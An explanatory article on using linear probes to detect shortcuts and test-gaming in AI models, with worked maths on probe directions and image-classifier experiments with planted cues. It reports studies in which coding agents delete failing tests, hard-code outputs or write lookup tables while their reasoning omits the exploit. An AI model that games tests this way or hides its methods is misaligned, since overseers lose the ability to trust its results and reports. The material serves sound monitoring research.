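# Linear probes for detecting shortcuts and test-gaming in AI models

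## What a linear probe is and what it is asked to detect

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the numbers a neural network computes internally and estimates whether some property is present. Researchers first used probes to study how networks represent images and text. They now also use them to check whether a model took a shortcut, meaning that it got the answer or the score without doing the intended task.

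A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs tests and revises its work based on the results. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent programming problems with two files, one for the program and one that checks the program on a few examples. They told the agent to make the test file print "ALL PASS" by any means, and it could edit both files. The agent can do this by fixing the bug in the program or by deleting the test case that exposes the bug. Either way the file prints "ALL PASS", so a grader that looks only for those words gives both attempts full marks.

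Deleting the test case is an example of test-gaming, which means satisfying the grader without doing the task. When the grader also supplies the reward in training, this is usually called reward hacking. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning method, has the model produce several answers to one prompt, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and makes the above-average answers more likely. If three of eight attempts pass by editing the test and the five honest attempts fail, training reinforces the editing.

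### From activations to a score

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Researchers usually read activations from the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. Qwen3-8B, the main model in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a 600-token reply yields 21,600 activations, or about 88 million numbers.

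A linear probe reduces one activation to a single number. Write h for the activation, w for a list of weights of the same length, and b for a constant:

score = w·h + b

The dot means multiplying each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adding up the products. With a toy activation of (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (0.5, 1, 2) and b = −0.2, the score is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A case counts as positive if its score is above a threshold. Many probes also apply a logistic function, which converts the score to a value between 0 and 1 without changing the order of cases.

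A reply has many activations, so researchers must also choose how to combine their scores. The simplest rule is to average over all tokens, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe as a baseline in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Averaging dilutes the evidence when only a few tokens in a long text carry it, and both they and Jiang and colleagues got better results from rules that give more weight to the highest-scoring tokens.

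Researchers compute the weights from the activations of labeled examples, such as cheating and honest cases, usually in one of two ways. Logistic regression adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The difference-of-means method subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples and uses the result as w. The two methods can give different weights on the same data because logistic regression also accounts for how the activations spread around their averages.

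A difference of means isolates a property most cleanly when it is computed from contrast pairs, which are pairs of inputs written to differ only in that property. For example, one input might be a multiplication question and the other the same question plus a line reporting a professor's guess at the answer. The arithmetic is identical in both, so it cancels in the subtraction, and what remains should come from the guess. Perfect matching is hard to achieve, and the probe may instead detect a confound, which is another property that differs between the positive and negative examples along with the intended one. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had models write stories about 50 kinds of task going well or badly, and told them to avoid emotional words and any outright statement of how the task was going. Without that rule, the direction might have tracked gloomy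 vocabulary. The subtraction can also be done without specially written pairs. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) built a direction from passages in real transcripts where a coding agent hacked or declined to hack.

Probes in this form go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers to the inner layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. The probes did not affect the network, and they showed that the image classes became easier to separate from one layer to the next.

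### Measuring how well a probe ranks cases

The standard measure of a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, counting a tie as half. Suppose a probe gives three cheating attempts scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest attempts scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a cheating attempt with an honest one. The cheating attempt scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

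AUROC involves no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes but can mislead anyone who plans to use a probe. In the same example, a threshold of 0.65 catches two cheats and raises no false alarm, while 0.35 catches all three and also flags an honest attempt. The right choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how rare cheating is. When Jiang and colleagues made the test file read-only and removed the wording that permitted shortcuts, they found 37 shortcuts in 4,000 attempts. There, even a probe with an excellent AUROC would raise about 40 false alarms at a threshold that flagged 1% of the honest attempts, which is more than the number of shortcuts.

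### Present, represented, relied on

A high AUROC shows that a probe can tell two sets of examples apart, but not what feature it detects, so it is easy to overclaim about shortcuts. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of sorting photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background, a spurious cue, correlates with the correct label even though the task is to classify the bird. By the survey's definitions, the spurious correlation is in the data, and a shortcut occurs only when a model bases its decision on it.

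The model may also represent the background, in the sense that we can recover it from the activations, and still classify the bird by its shape. Each of the three claims needs its own evidence. We can tell whether the picture contains water by looking at it. To test whether the model represents water, we can fit a probe and check it on new pictures. To test whether the model relies on water, we can put the same bird in front of a forest, or remove the information about water from the activations, and see whether the answer changes.

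A probe can read information that the network doesn't use at all. This is a good reason not to infer that a network relies on information just because it represents it, as probing papers have often done. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, whose weights were still random. The random layers helped reduce the probes' error from 8% to 2%. The image already contained the digit's identity, and the layers happened to put it in a form that was easier for the probes to read. Trained models carry unused information too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, mentions leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

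Direct tests have also found a gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on vision models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. Probe results can therefore overstate a representation's role or miss a representation that matters. The misses may be partly due to linear probes being restricted to a weighted sum of activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that when a linear probe fails, it may only show that the information is not encoded linearly.

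To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers usually intervene on that information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends selectively removing or changing it and checking whether later computations change as expected. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 and called it amnesic probing. They removed the information a probe had identified and measured the model's behaviour afterwards. According to the summary in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that a probe's performance does not necessarily correlate with the information's importance to the task.

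The choice of training examples affects what a linear probe learns to detect. If every positive example contains the professor's guess and every negative example lacks it, the probe will learn to detect whether the guess is present. A probe meant to detect reliance on the guess needs examples that all contain it, with labels that mark whether it changed the model's answer. Even then, the probe may instead detect something correlated with reliance, such as the difficulty of the question.

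### Recognising a test, attempting to game it, succeeding

With test-gaming, it is similarly easy to confuse recognising a test, trying to game it, and succeeding. A model may recognise that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and still solve the test honestly. An agent that tries to game a test by deleting one failing case may still fail on another.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish attempted shortcuts from successful ones. They classify each trajectory, which is the full record of a model's one try at a task, including its code revisions and the feedback it received. A trajectory counts as an attempted shortcut if the final files show tampering with tests, hard-coded outputs, special treatment of the visible examples, or some other bypass of the evaluation. It counts as a successful one only if the program also passes the visible tests and fails a hidden set of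 12. Among 15,200 trajectories where the agent could edit the tests, 2,478 contained an attempt and 333 a successful one. Whether a probe should target attempts or successes depends on its use. Successes matter for deciding which benchmark scores to discard. For training, Jiang and colleagues argue for targeting attempts, because training should discourage even those that fail.

An agent may also consider a hack without attempting it. Meek and colleagues had a language model label passages in transcripts as hacking, then found that some of those passages only discussed a possible hack, which the agent sometimes went on to reject. For one of their methods, they ran a second round of labelling and kept only the passages where the agent committed to the hack. A probe fitted to the original labels could learn to detect deliberation, and would then flag an agent that considered a hack and rejected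 it.

A probe may also respond to conditions that make cheating more likely, rather than to cheating itself. In Qwen3.6-27B, activation along the direction that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues derived from their stories rose over the turns before the model tampered with a test. But 73% of the runs without cheating also reached, at some point, the level at which the cheating runs cheated. The probe measures something like how badly the work is going, which is related to the risk of cheating but doesn't show whether the model is cheating.

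*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes probes meant to detect whether the model judges a solution to be correct, whether it predicts that the grader will accept it, and whether it is reasoning about an exploit. The probes read the model's activations while it assesses a fixed solution. If they had read the activations while the model wrote its own solution, they might have detected only the action it was taking.

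### Why read activations at all

Reading what a model writes is simpler than using a probe, and it can reveal some shortcuts. In the opening case, comparing the old test file with the new one would show the deletion. Other shortcuts leave less of a trace, and the model's account of its own work may not help. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, trained models to repair faulty code and rewarded them only for passing the visible tests. The models learned to write lookup tables, which list the expected answer to each visible test. Their pass rate approached 100% on visible tests but levelled off at around 32% on hidden tests. After standard GRPO training, the written reasoning almost never mentioned the table, even though the models often used one. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses the term "implicit reward hacking" for cases where plausible but fabricated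 reasoning masks an exploit.

Models vary widely in how often their reasoning leaves out the real cause of an answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and planted six kinds of hints. Among cases where a hint changed the answer, the share in which the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another. The model's thinking can also contain evidence that its final answer lacks. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint, words related to the hint appeared in the thinking but not in the answer shown to the user. Anyone with access to the thinking should therefore read it before using a probe. Activations become attractive when the thinking is unavailable or doesn't mention what caused the answer, but these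 studies don't show that activations contain what the text omits, so experiments need to test this in each case.

Probes also add little computation, because the model already computes the activations they read. Kramár and colleagues studied a different task, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, and their probes matched the accuracy of monitors built on large language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. In the coding experiments, a probe on the activations took about 3 milliseconds per trajectory and could give a score while the agent was still writing. Probes that first ran the model again on a question about its honesty took 31 to 33 milliseconds. The main expense is labelling the trajectories, and Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 136,900 of them individually.

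## How the two kinds of probe differ mathematically

An activation with only two entries is enough to show why logistic regression and the difference of means can give different weights on the same data. Let t be 1 if the model took the shortcut and 0 if it didn't. Let d be an unrelated property that varies from case to case, such as the difficulty of the problem, on a scale where it follows a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1). The first entry mixes the two, and the second contains only the difficulty:

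x₁ = t + d

x₂ = d

A shortcut on an easy problem with d = −0.8 gives the activation (0.2, −0.8). An honest attempt at a hard problem with d = 1.1 gives (1.1, 1.1).

### The difference of means as a regression

Over many problems, d averages zero in both groups. The shortcuts therefore average (1, 0), the honest attempts average (0, 0), and the difference of means is (1, 0). This is how the activation moves when the model takes the shortcut and nothing else changes.

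With these weights the score is x₁, so the honest attempt above scores 1.1 and the shortcut scores 0.2, although the shortcut should score higher. For a random shortcut with difficulty d and a random honest attempt with difficulty d′, the shortcut's score minus the honest attempt's score is 1 + d − d′, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

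The same direction comes out of a regression. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, studied concept activation vectors, which are directions that stand for a human-understandable concept in a network's activations. Researchers usually take them from the weights of a linear classifier, which predicts the label from the activation. Pahde and colleagues run the regression the other way and predict each entry of the activation from the label. They call the result a pattern:

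pattern = cov(x, t) / var(t)

Here cov(x, t) is the covariance of each entry with the label. For labels of 0 and 1, the pattern is exactly the difference of means. Let p be the share of positive examples, and let m₊ and m₋ be the average activations of the two groups. The average of all activations is p·m₊ + (1 − p)·m₋, so

cov(x, t) = p·m₊ − p·[p·m₊ + (1 − p)·m₋] = p(1 − p)(m₊ − m₋)

The variance of a 0-or-1 label is p(1 − p). The covariance contains the same factor, so dividing it by the variance leaves m₊ − m₋. If half the cases in the example are shortcuts, the covariance is (0.25, 0), the variance is 0.25, and the pattern is (1, 0). If one case in a hundred is a shortcut, the covariance is (0.0099, 0) and the variance is 0.0099, so the pattern is still (1, 0).

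### How a classifier uses the noise

Weights of the form (1, v) give the score t + (1 + v)d. A shortcut raises this score by 1 whatever v is, so v affects only the noise. Among cases with the same label, the variance of the score is (1 + v)², which is zero at v = −1. The score then equals t, so the two cases above score 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 and 1.1 − 1.1 = 0, and the AUROC is 1.

Logistic regression finds such weights, and so does a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the groups. Pahde and colleagues prove that if two sets of weights give the same average scores but one has less variance, logistic regression is expected to fit better with the less variable one. They prove a similar result for the support vector machine when the sample is large enough. A standard formula for a classifier that takes noise into account, Fisher's linear discriminant,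 makes the link to the difference of means explicit:

w = Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋)

Σ is the covariance of the activations within a group. If all entries are equally noisy and their noise is uncorrelated, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the two methods give the same direction. In the example, the entries share all their noise, so Σ has no inverse. Adding independent noise of variance s² to each entry makes Σ invertible, and the formula then gives weights proportional to (1, −1/(1 + s²)), which approach (1, −1) as s² shrinks.

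The weights of a classifier thus depend on the noise as well as on the shortcut. If the second entry were minus the difficulty, x₂ = −d, the best weights would be (1, 1). If x₂ were 2d, they would be (1, −0.5). The difference of means is (1, 0) in all these cases. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) used almost the same two-entry example in *Learning how to explain neural networks* and concluded that the unrelated component (the "distractor") largely determines the direction of the weights.

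The units of each entry can also affect a probe's direction. Multiplying x₁ by 10 changes the difference of means to (10, 0), which points the same way as before. It changes the classifier's weights to (0.1, −1), which point almost entirely along the second entry, even though that entry contains no information about the shortcut. Putting all entries on a common scale before fitting avoids this particular problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that researchers commonly skip this step.

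In practice, most classifiers also penalize large weights, which moves their direction toward the difference of means. In ridge regression, a least-squares method with such a penalty, a penalty of strength λ has the same effect on the direction as adding independent noise of variance λ to every entry. In the example, λ = 1 gives the direction (1, −0.5). *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the groups are the same size and the penalty is heavy enough, ridge regression gives approximately the difference of means, up to scale. How much a logistic regression probe differs from a difference-of-means probe therefore depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

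### When the noise changes

Suppose the model moves to a setting where x₂ no longer tracks difficulty and is instead independent noise e with variance 1. The classifier's score x₁ − x₂ becomes t + d − e. The difference between the scores of a random shortcut and a random honest attempt now has mean 1 and variance 4, so the AUROC falls to Φ(1/2), or about 0.69. The difference-of-means probe ignores x₂, so its AUROC stays at 0.76.

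| Weights | AUROC while x₂ = d | AUROC once x₂ is independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), difference of means | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| (1, −0.5), ridge regression with λ = 1 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| (1, −1), classifier without a penalty | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The classifier sometimes transfers better than the difference of means. If x₂ still equals d but the new problems vary twice as much in difficulty, the difference of means drops to Φ(1/(2√2)), or 0.64, while the classifier still ranks every case correctly. A change in the relation between the entries hurts the classifier, while the difference of means does worse as the noise it doesn't cancel grows. We usually don't know in advance which change a new setting will bring, so we have to measure transfer.

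### Detecting a shortcut and removing it

For detection alone, the classifier is the natural choice as long as the new data resemble the training data. Pahde and colleagues agree, although they argue for patterns in other uses. In their image networks, classifiers separated the examples better, but patterns lay closer to the true direction of the concept. The distinction comes from brain imaging. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) gives the example of a surgeon deciding where to remove tissue. The surgeon mainly needs to know where a cognitive function originates, but a classifier can give a large weight to a region just because it helps cancel noise.

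Editing a model's activations raises the same problem. Suppose we want to steer the model away from the shortcut by changing the activation (1 + d, d) into an honest one. Subtracting the difference of means gives (d, d), the activation of an honest attempt at the same problem. If we instead move along the classifier's direction, we subtract (0.5, −0.5) to lower its score by the same amount, which gives (d + 0.5, d + 0.5). The classifier's score is again 0, but this is the activation of an honest attempt at a harder problem.

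Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it, and the result differs between the two probes. Removing (1, 0) leaves (0, d), from which no probe can recover t. Removing (1, −1) leaves (d + t/2, d + t/2). The old classifier then scores every case 0, but a new probe can still detect the shortcut with an AUROC of Φ(0.5/√2), or about 0.64. Removing the new probe's direction as well would eliminate the remaining shortcut information, but it would set both entries to zero and delete the difficulty too. A researcher who removed only (1, −1) and saw no change in behaviour might wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the shortcut information.

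Removing the classifier's direction can also be better if the model's later layers compute x₁ − x₂ themselves, because removing (1, −1) sets their result to exactly 0. Removing (1, 0) leaves them with −d, so they would process an easy problem as if it contained some evidence of a shortcut. The better edit depends on how later layers use the activation, which can't be determined from either probe's weights.

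The choice of direction can also distort a test of whether the model relies on the concept. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) moves the activation slightly along the concept's direction and checks whether the output goes up or down. Suppose the output depends only on x₂, so the model uses difficulty but not t. Moving along (1, 0) correctly leaves the output unchanged, but moving along (1, −1) lowers x₂ and therefore the output, which wrongly suggests that the model uses the shortcut information. Pahde and colleagues built such a two-dimensional example and found that the classifier-based result varied with the angle of the noise, even though their model was insensitive to the concept.

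A classifier's weights can be converted back into a pattern. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses the formula a = Σₓw, where w is the weights, a is the pattern and Σₓ is the covariance of the inputs over all examples. In the example, with equal groups, Σₓ has rows (1.25, 1) and (1, 1), so the weights (1, −1) give (0.25, 0), which again points along (1, 0). The conversion is less reliable when the classifier was trained with a penalty. The ridge weights (1, −0.5) give (0.75, 0.5), which still contains a good deal of difficulty.

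### Confounds in the difference of means

A difference of means contains every average difference between the two sets of examples. Suppose an activation is the sum of a shortcut component t·a and another component f·c, where a and c are directions and f is some other property of the case. The difference of means is then

a + (average f in positives − average f in negatives)·c

Contrast pairs are meant to make the bracketed term zero. If the pairs are imperfectly matched, the confound enters the direction in proportion to the mismatch. In the running example, suppose the shortcuts happen on problems that are half a standard deviation harder. The difference of means becomes (1.5, 0.5). This probe has an AUROC of about 0.81 on test data with the same imbalance, but 0.70 on data where difficulty is equal in both groups. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set would not reveal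 this drop, because it would have the same imbalance.

The classifier does better here because x₁ − x₂ still equals t. It can cancel the confound only because difficulty also varies within each group and x₂ measures it separately. If a confound occurs in every positive example and no negative one, no fitting method can use the labels to separate it from the intended property. For instance, adding a professor's guess to a prompt also makes the prompt longer. Adding an irrelevant line of equal length to the negative example removes that difference.

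The negative examples affect the subtraction as much as the positive ones, so they need to be chosen with as much care. Schnoor and colleagues point out that researchers often choose them rather arbitrarily. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) found that this choice could substantially change what a direction meant in a skin-cancer classifier. For a coding agent, comparing successful cheats with honest attempts that mostly failed would produce a direction that partly represents "the tests pass". Using honest attempts that passed as the negative examples would remove that component.

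Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't remove a confound. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for bird attributes with and without balancing the species in the two groups, and the mismatch between the directions became more visible as the sample grew. The balanced version takes the difference within each species, then averages the differences. The equivalent for test-gaming would be to subtract honest attempts from cheating attempts at the same programming problem, then average over problems.

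### How much a direction varies with few examples

Even without a confound, a direction computed from a small sample is partly noise. For independent examples, the covariance of the difference of means is

Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples and Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances within each group. With ten of each in the running example, each entry of the direction has a variance of 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2, or a standard deviation of 0.45. Instead of (1, 0), a researcher could easily get (1.45, 0.45) or (0.55, −0.45). Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many examples.

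The formula also shows why rare positives are such a constraint. Jiang and colleagues' stricter setting produced 37 shortcuts in 4,000 attempts. Comparing these with 37 honest attempts multiplies the within-group variance by 1/37 + 1/37, or 0.054. Using all 3,963 honest attempts halves the multiplier to 0.027, but no number of honest attempts can bring it below 1/37.

Real activations have thousands of entries, and the errors add up. For example, if there are 4,096 entries with independent noise of variance 1, and the true difference between the groups has length 3, the true direction would give an AUROC of 0.98. With 20 examples per group, the noise in the estimated direction has a length of about 20, and the AUROC on new cases is only about 0.62. With 2,000 examples per group, it is 0.96. Real noise is less evenly spread, so these numbers only illustrate the scale of the problem.

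Contrast pairs reduce variance as well as confounding. If two activations in the running example share d, a single pair gives (1 + d, d) − (d, d) = (1, 0) with no error. Real pairs match less closely, so some noise remains.

Classifiers also have to account for the covariance. The covariance matrix for 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million distinct numbers, too many for 40 examples to determine. Forty examples are also almost always perfectly separable, so many directions fit the training data equally well. Pahde and colleagues observed that classifier directions were sensitive to the penalty and the random seed, particularly with little data. These problems are a good reason to start with the difference of means when labels are scarce.

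TCAV's conclusion can be unstable even when the probe's direction is stable, because TCAV records only the sign of the output's response. In a 2026 analysis, Schnoor and colleagues show that when the true response is zero, the estimated response gets closer to zero as the sample grows but is still positive half the time at any sample size. For a weak response of 0.1 with noise of standard deviation 1, the sign is right 84% of the time with 100 examples and 98% with 400. A common remedy is to split the sample, compute a direction from each batch and average the resulting signs. With five batches of 20, however, each sign is right only 67% of the time. Schnoor and colleagues recommend computing one direction from the full sample and replacing the yes-or-no result with Φ(response/standard error). A response one standard error above zero then counts as 0.84 instead of 1.

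### Choosing a layer

The gap between the two methods can also depend on the layer at which researchers compute the direction. If a later layer computes x₁ − x₂ as a separate entry, the difference of means there ranks every case correctly. Kindermans and colleagues argue that cancelling distractors in this way is part of what successive layers do, since it makes the network's features less sensitive to irrelevant variation.

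A direction from one layer also may not have the same effect in another. Nicolson and colleagues call two directions consistent if adding the first at an earlier layer and running the network forward has the same result as adding the second at the later layer. They argue that concept vectors don't meet this condition in general, and recommend computing them at several layers. Their experiments used image networks, but a direction's meaning may also change between layers of a language model, because every layer adds to the residual stream.

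Trying many layers and picking the best one inflates its AUROC. With 20 positive and 20 negative test cases, a useless probe has an average AUROC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The best of 36 independent useless probes would reach about 0.70 by luck. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation is smaller, but researchers should still choose the layer on one set of examples and report the AUROC on another. A layer with an excellent AUROC may also be too late in the model for steering, because few layers remain to act on the change.

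### Choosing which tokens to read

Using only the last token takes the least compute. It works if the activation there contains the relevant information from earlier tokens. The last token must also be the same in both groups. If the positive examples end in a full stop and the negative ones in a closing bracket, the punctuation becomes a confound. Contrast pairs that differ early in the prompt and end identically avoid this.

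Averaging over tokens works well when the evidence is weak but spread across many tokens. Because a linear probe is a weighted sum, averaging the activations and then scoring them gives the same result as scoring every token and averaging the scores. Taking the maximum works well when a few tokens carry strong evidence, but the probe must score each token before we pick the highest score.

Whether a probe averages its token scores or takes their maximum can greatly affect how well it detects a shortcut. Suppose a reply has 600 tokens and each token's score has independent standard normal noise. If a shortcut raises the score by 4 at just five tokens, the average gives an AUROC of about 0.72 and the maximum gives more than 0.99. If it raises the score by 0.1 at every token, the average gives 0.96 and the maximum only about 0.58. Deleting a test case might produce the first pattern, and a general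 intention to cheat might produce the second.

Another drawback of the maximum is that it grows with the length of the text. A threshold that flags 1% of honest 600-token replies would flag almost 10% of honest 6,000-token replies under the same assumptions, because there are ten times as many chances for a high score. If cheating attempts also tend to be longer than honest ones, a probe that takes the maximum could rank them higher without detecting anything about cheating.

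## Experiments with planted cues

A researcher who inserts a spurious cue into the data knows which examples contain it and can produce the same examples without it. Researchers developed the main methods on image classifiers, where the cue can be as simple as a date stamp on a photograph. A model may not use a planted cue, so these experiments also need to measure how much the model relies on it.

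### The TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV to measure how much a concept matters to a network's classification. To find a direction for stripes, they fitted a linear classifier that separates the activations of striped photos from those of random photos. Let v be this direction, scaled to length 1, and let g(h) be the network's output for the class "zebra" when the activation is h. The sensitivity of one photo is

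S = ∇g(h)·v

The gradient ∇g(h) lists how fast the output changes with each entry of the activation, so S is the rate at which the zebra output rises as the activation moves toward stripes. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which that rate is positive:

TCAV = (zebra photos with S > 0) / (all zebra photos)

If the output rises for 80 of 100 zebra photos, the score is 0.8, whether the rises are large or tiny.

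Even a random set of photos produces a direction, and a meaningless direction can get an extreme score. If the later layers only computed a weighted sum, for instance, the gradient would be the same for every photo, so S would have the same sign for all of them and almost every direction would score exactly 0 or 1. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues typically fitted the direction 500 times, with a new batch of random photos each time, and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. In one layer of a widely used image network, dots got a high score for zebras, but the test rejected it.

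Every run uses the same concept photos, so the test can't detect a confound in them. Sorting other photos along the direction gives a rough check. When Kim and colleagues sorted photos of stripes along a direction for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, so the direction may partly have represented suits and ties.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" (Kim et al., 2018) describes an experiment with a planted cue. The researchers captioned photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with the name of the class. They made four versions of this dataset, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words, and trained a network on each. To estimate whether a network had learned to use the picture or the caption, they measured its accuracy on photos without captions. Accuracy on cabs stayed high in all four networks, while accuracy on cucumbers rose as the captions became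 less reliable. The TCAV scores for the picture showed the same pattern. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, were much less informative. Fifty people used these maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network, and they were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Accuracy on photos without captions only approximately measures how much a network relies on captions, because a network that does well without them may still follow one that is present. Writing "cucumber" on a photo of a cab would test this reliance more directly, because the picture and the caption would then indicate different answers.

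### Finding and removing an artefact

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic, but an investigation in 1907 found that he was reading his examiner's body language. Researchers use his name for models that get the right answer from a spurious cue. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) developed a procedure to find such a cue in an image classifier, represent it as a direction and remove it.

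To find the cue, they compute a heatmap for each image showing which regions contributed to the classification, then group similar heatmaps within each class. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, one group of garbage trucks had heatmaps concentrated on a watermark. A person still has to decide which groups are suspicious. For swimming trunks, the two most distinctive of 32 groups were ordinary pictures of trunks, and the third showed bare male torsos, a likely shortcut.

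The next step is to fit a direction that separates images with the artefact from images without it, using only images of the same class. If we compared watermarked garbage trucks with clean photos of everything else, the direction would represent garbage trucks as well as the watermark. In their simplest model, the artefact adds the same vector to every activation, and the best estimate of that vector is the difference between the class's mean activations with and without the artefact. For neural networks, they instead used the weights of a support vector machine as the direction.

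To remove the artefact, they move every activation to the same position along the direction:

h′ = h − (v·h − v·z)v

Here z is the average activation of the clean images. With v = (1, 0) and z = (1, 2), an activation of (5, 3) becomes (1, 3). The first entry changes to its average value for clean images, and the second stays the same. The method assumes that the network represents everything else at right angles to v. If it doesn't, the method also damages features the task needs.

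Removing a probe's direction from an activation can test whether the network relies on that direction, which the probe's accuracy can't show. The later layers process the changed activation with their original weights, so if the output changes, they must have used something along the removed direction.

To interpret the result, we need the network's accuracy with and without the artefact, before and after removing the direction. Suppose a network classifies 90% of clean photos correctly but only 40% of the same photos with a watermark, so the watermark affects its answers. If removing the direction raises accuracy on watermarked photos to 85% and leaves clean photos at 90%, the direction captures most of the watermark information the network was using. If accuracy on clean photos falls to 60%, the direction also contained useful features. If accuracy on watermarked photos stays at 40%, the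 direction is wrong or incomplete.

This check requires the original weights. Anders and colleagues also describe a variant that adds the artefact to images of other classes and continues training, so that the artefact no longer indicates one class. The resulting network may be better, but the improvement could come from the extra training and wouldn't show what the original network relied on.

### When a planted cue has no effect

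A coloured-digit experiment by Anders and colleagues shows how much networks can differ in their reliance on similar cues. For each of the ten digits, they trained a separate network after colouring 20% of that digit's training images and leaving all other images white. The networks classified 98% to 99% of ordinary validation images correctly. When the researchers gave every validation image the planted colour, accuracy fell below 30% for the networks trained with coloured 0s, 3s, 6s, 7s or 9s. These networks tended to assign coloured images to the digit coloured in training.

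The network trained with coloured 2s also lost accuracy, but its errors weren't concentrated on the digit 2. It may have done worse simply because the images looked unfamiliar. To show that a network relies on a cue, it therefore helps to check both that accuracy falls and that the errors are the kind the cue would cause.

The network for the digit 8 often misread coloured images as 8s, which showed that it used colour as a cue. But the heatmaps of coloured and white 8s didn't form clearly separate groups, so an investigator who relied on the grouping to find artefacts would have missed the cue.

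Searching the activations without labels can be even less reliable. In another experiment, Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on 25% of the airplane photos in a dataset and scored each image along the direction in which the activations of its class varied most. These scores identified the patched airplanes with an AUROC of only about 0.5. The same method had an AUROC of 1.0 when the researchers put the patch on 10% of all photos and relabelled those photos as airplanes. A patched frog labelled "airplane" stands out from the rest of its class more than a patched airplane does. When a cue appears alongside normal evidence for the right answer, the largest variation in the activations may be unrelated to the cue.

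### Comparing directions by their effects

Pahde and colleagues used planted cues to compare the difference of means with directions from several classifiers. In ISIC2019, a set of 25,331 skin images in eight diagnostic classes, they put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images. In a set of 12,611 hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, they brightened 20% of the images in one of five age groups. They then tested the networks on images without the cue and on images that all contained it. The accuracy of VGG16, a standard image network, was 82% on skin images without the timestamp and 28% when every image had it.

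They then trained each network for ten more passes through the data with an added penalty on S², the square of its sensitivity along the direction. The penalty discourages the network from using whatever the direction represents, so if the direction accurately represents the cue, the network should become less dependent on the cue. The table shows the accuracy of two of the networks.

| Network and direction | Skin, no timestamp | Skin, all with timestamp | X-rays, normal | X-rays, all brightened |
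|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, uncorrected | 82% | 28% | 78% | 50% |
| VGG16, logistic regression | 82% | 37% | 72% | 63% |
| VGG16, support vector machine | 81% | 36% | 69% | 70% |
| VGG16, difference of means | 80% | 69% | 78% | 75% |
| ResNet18, uncorrected | 84% | 54% | 76% | 48% |
| ResNet18, logistic regression | 83% | 60% | 73% | 74% |
| ResNet18, support vector machine | 82% | 59% | 74% | 73% |
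| ResNet18, difference of means | 76% | 73% | 75% | 67% |

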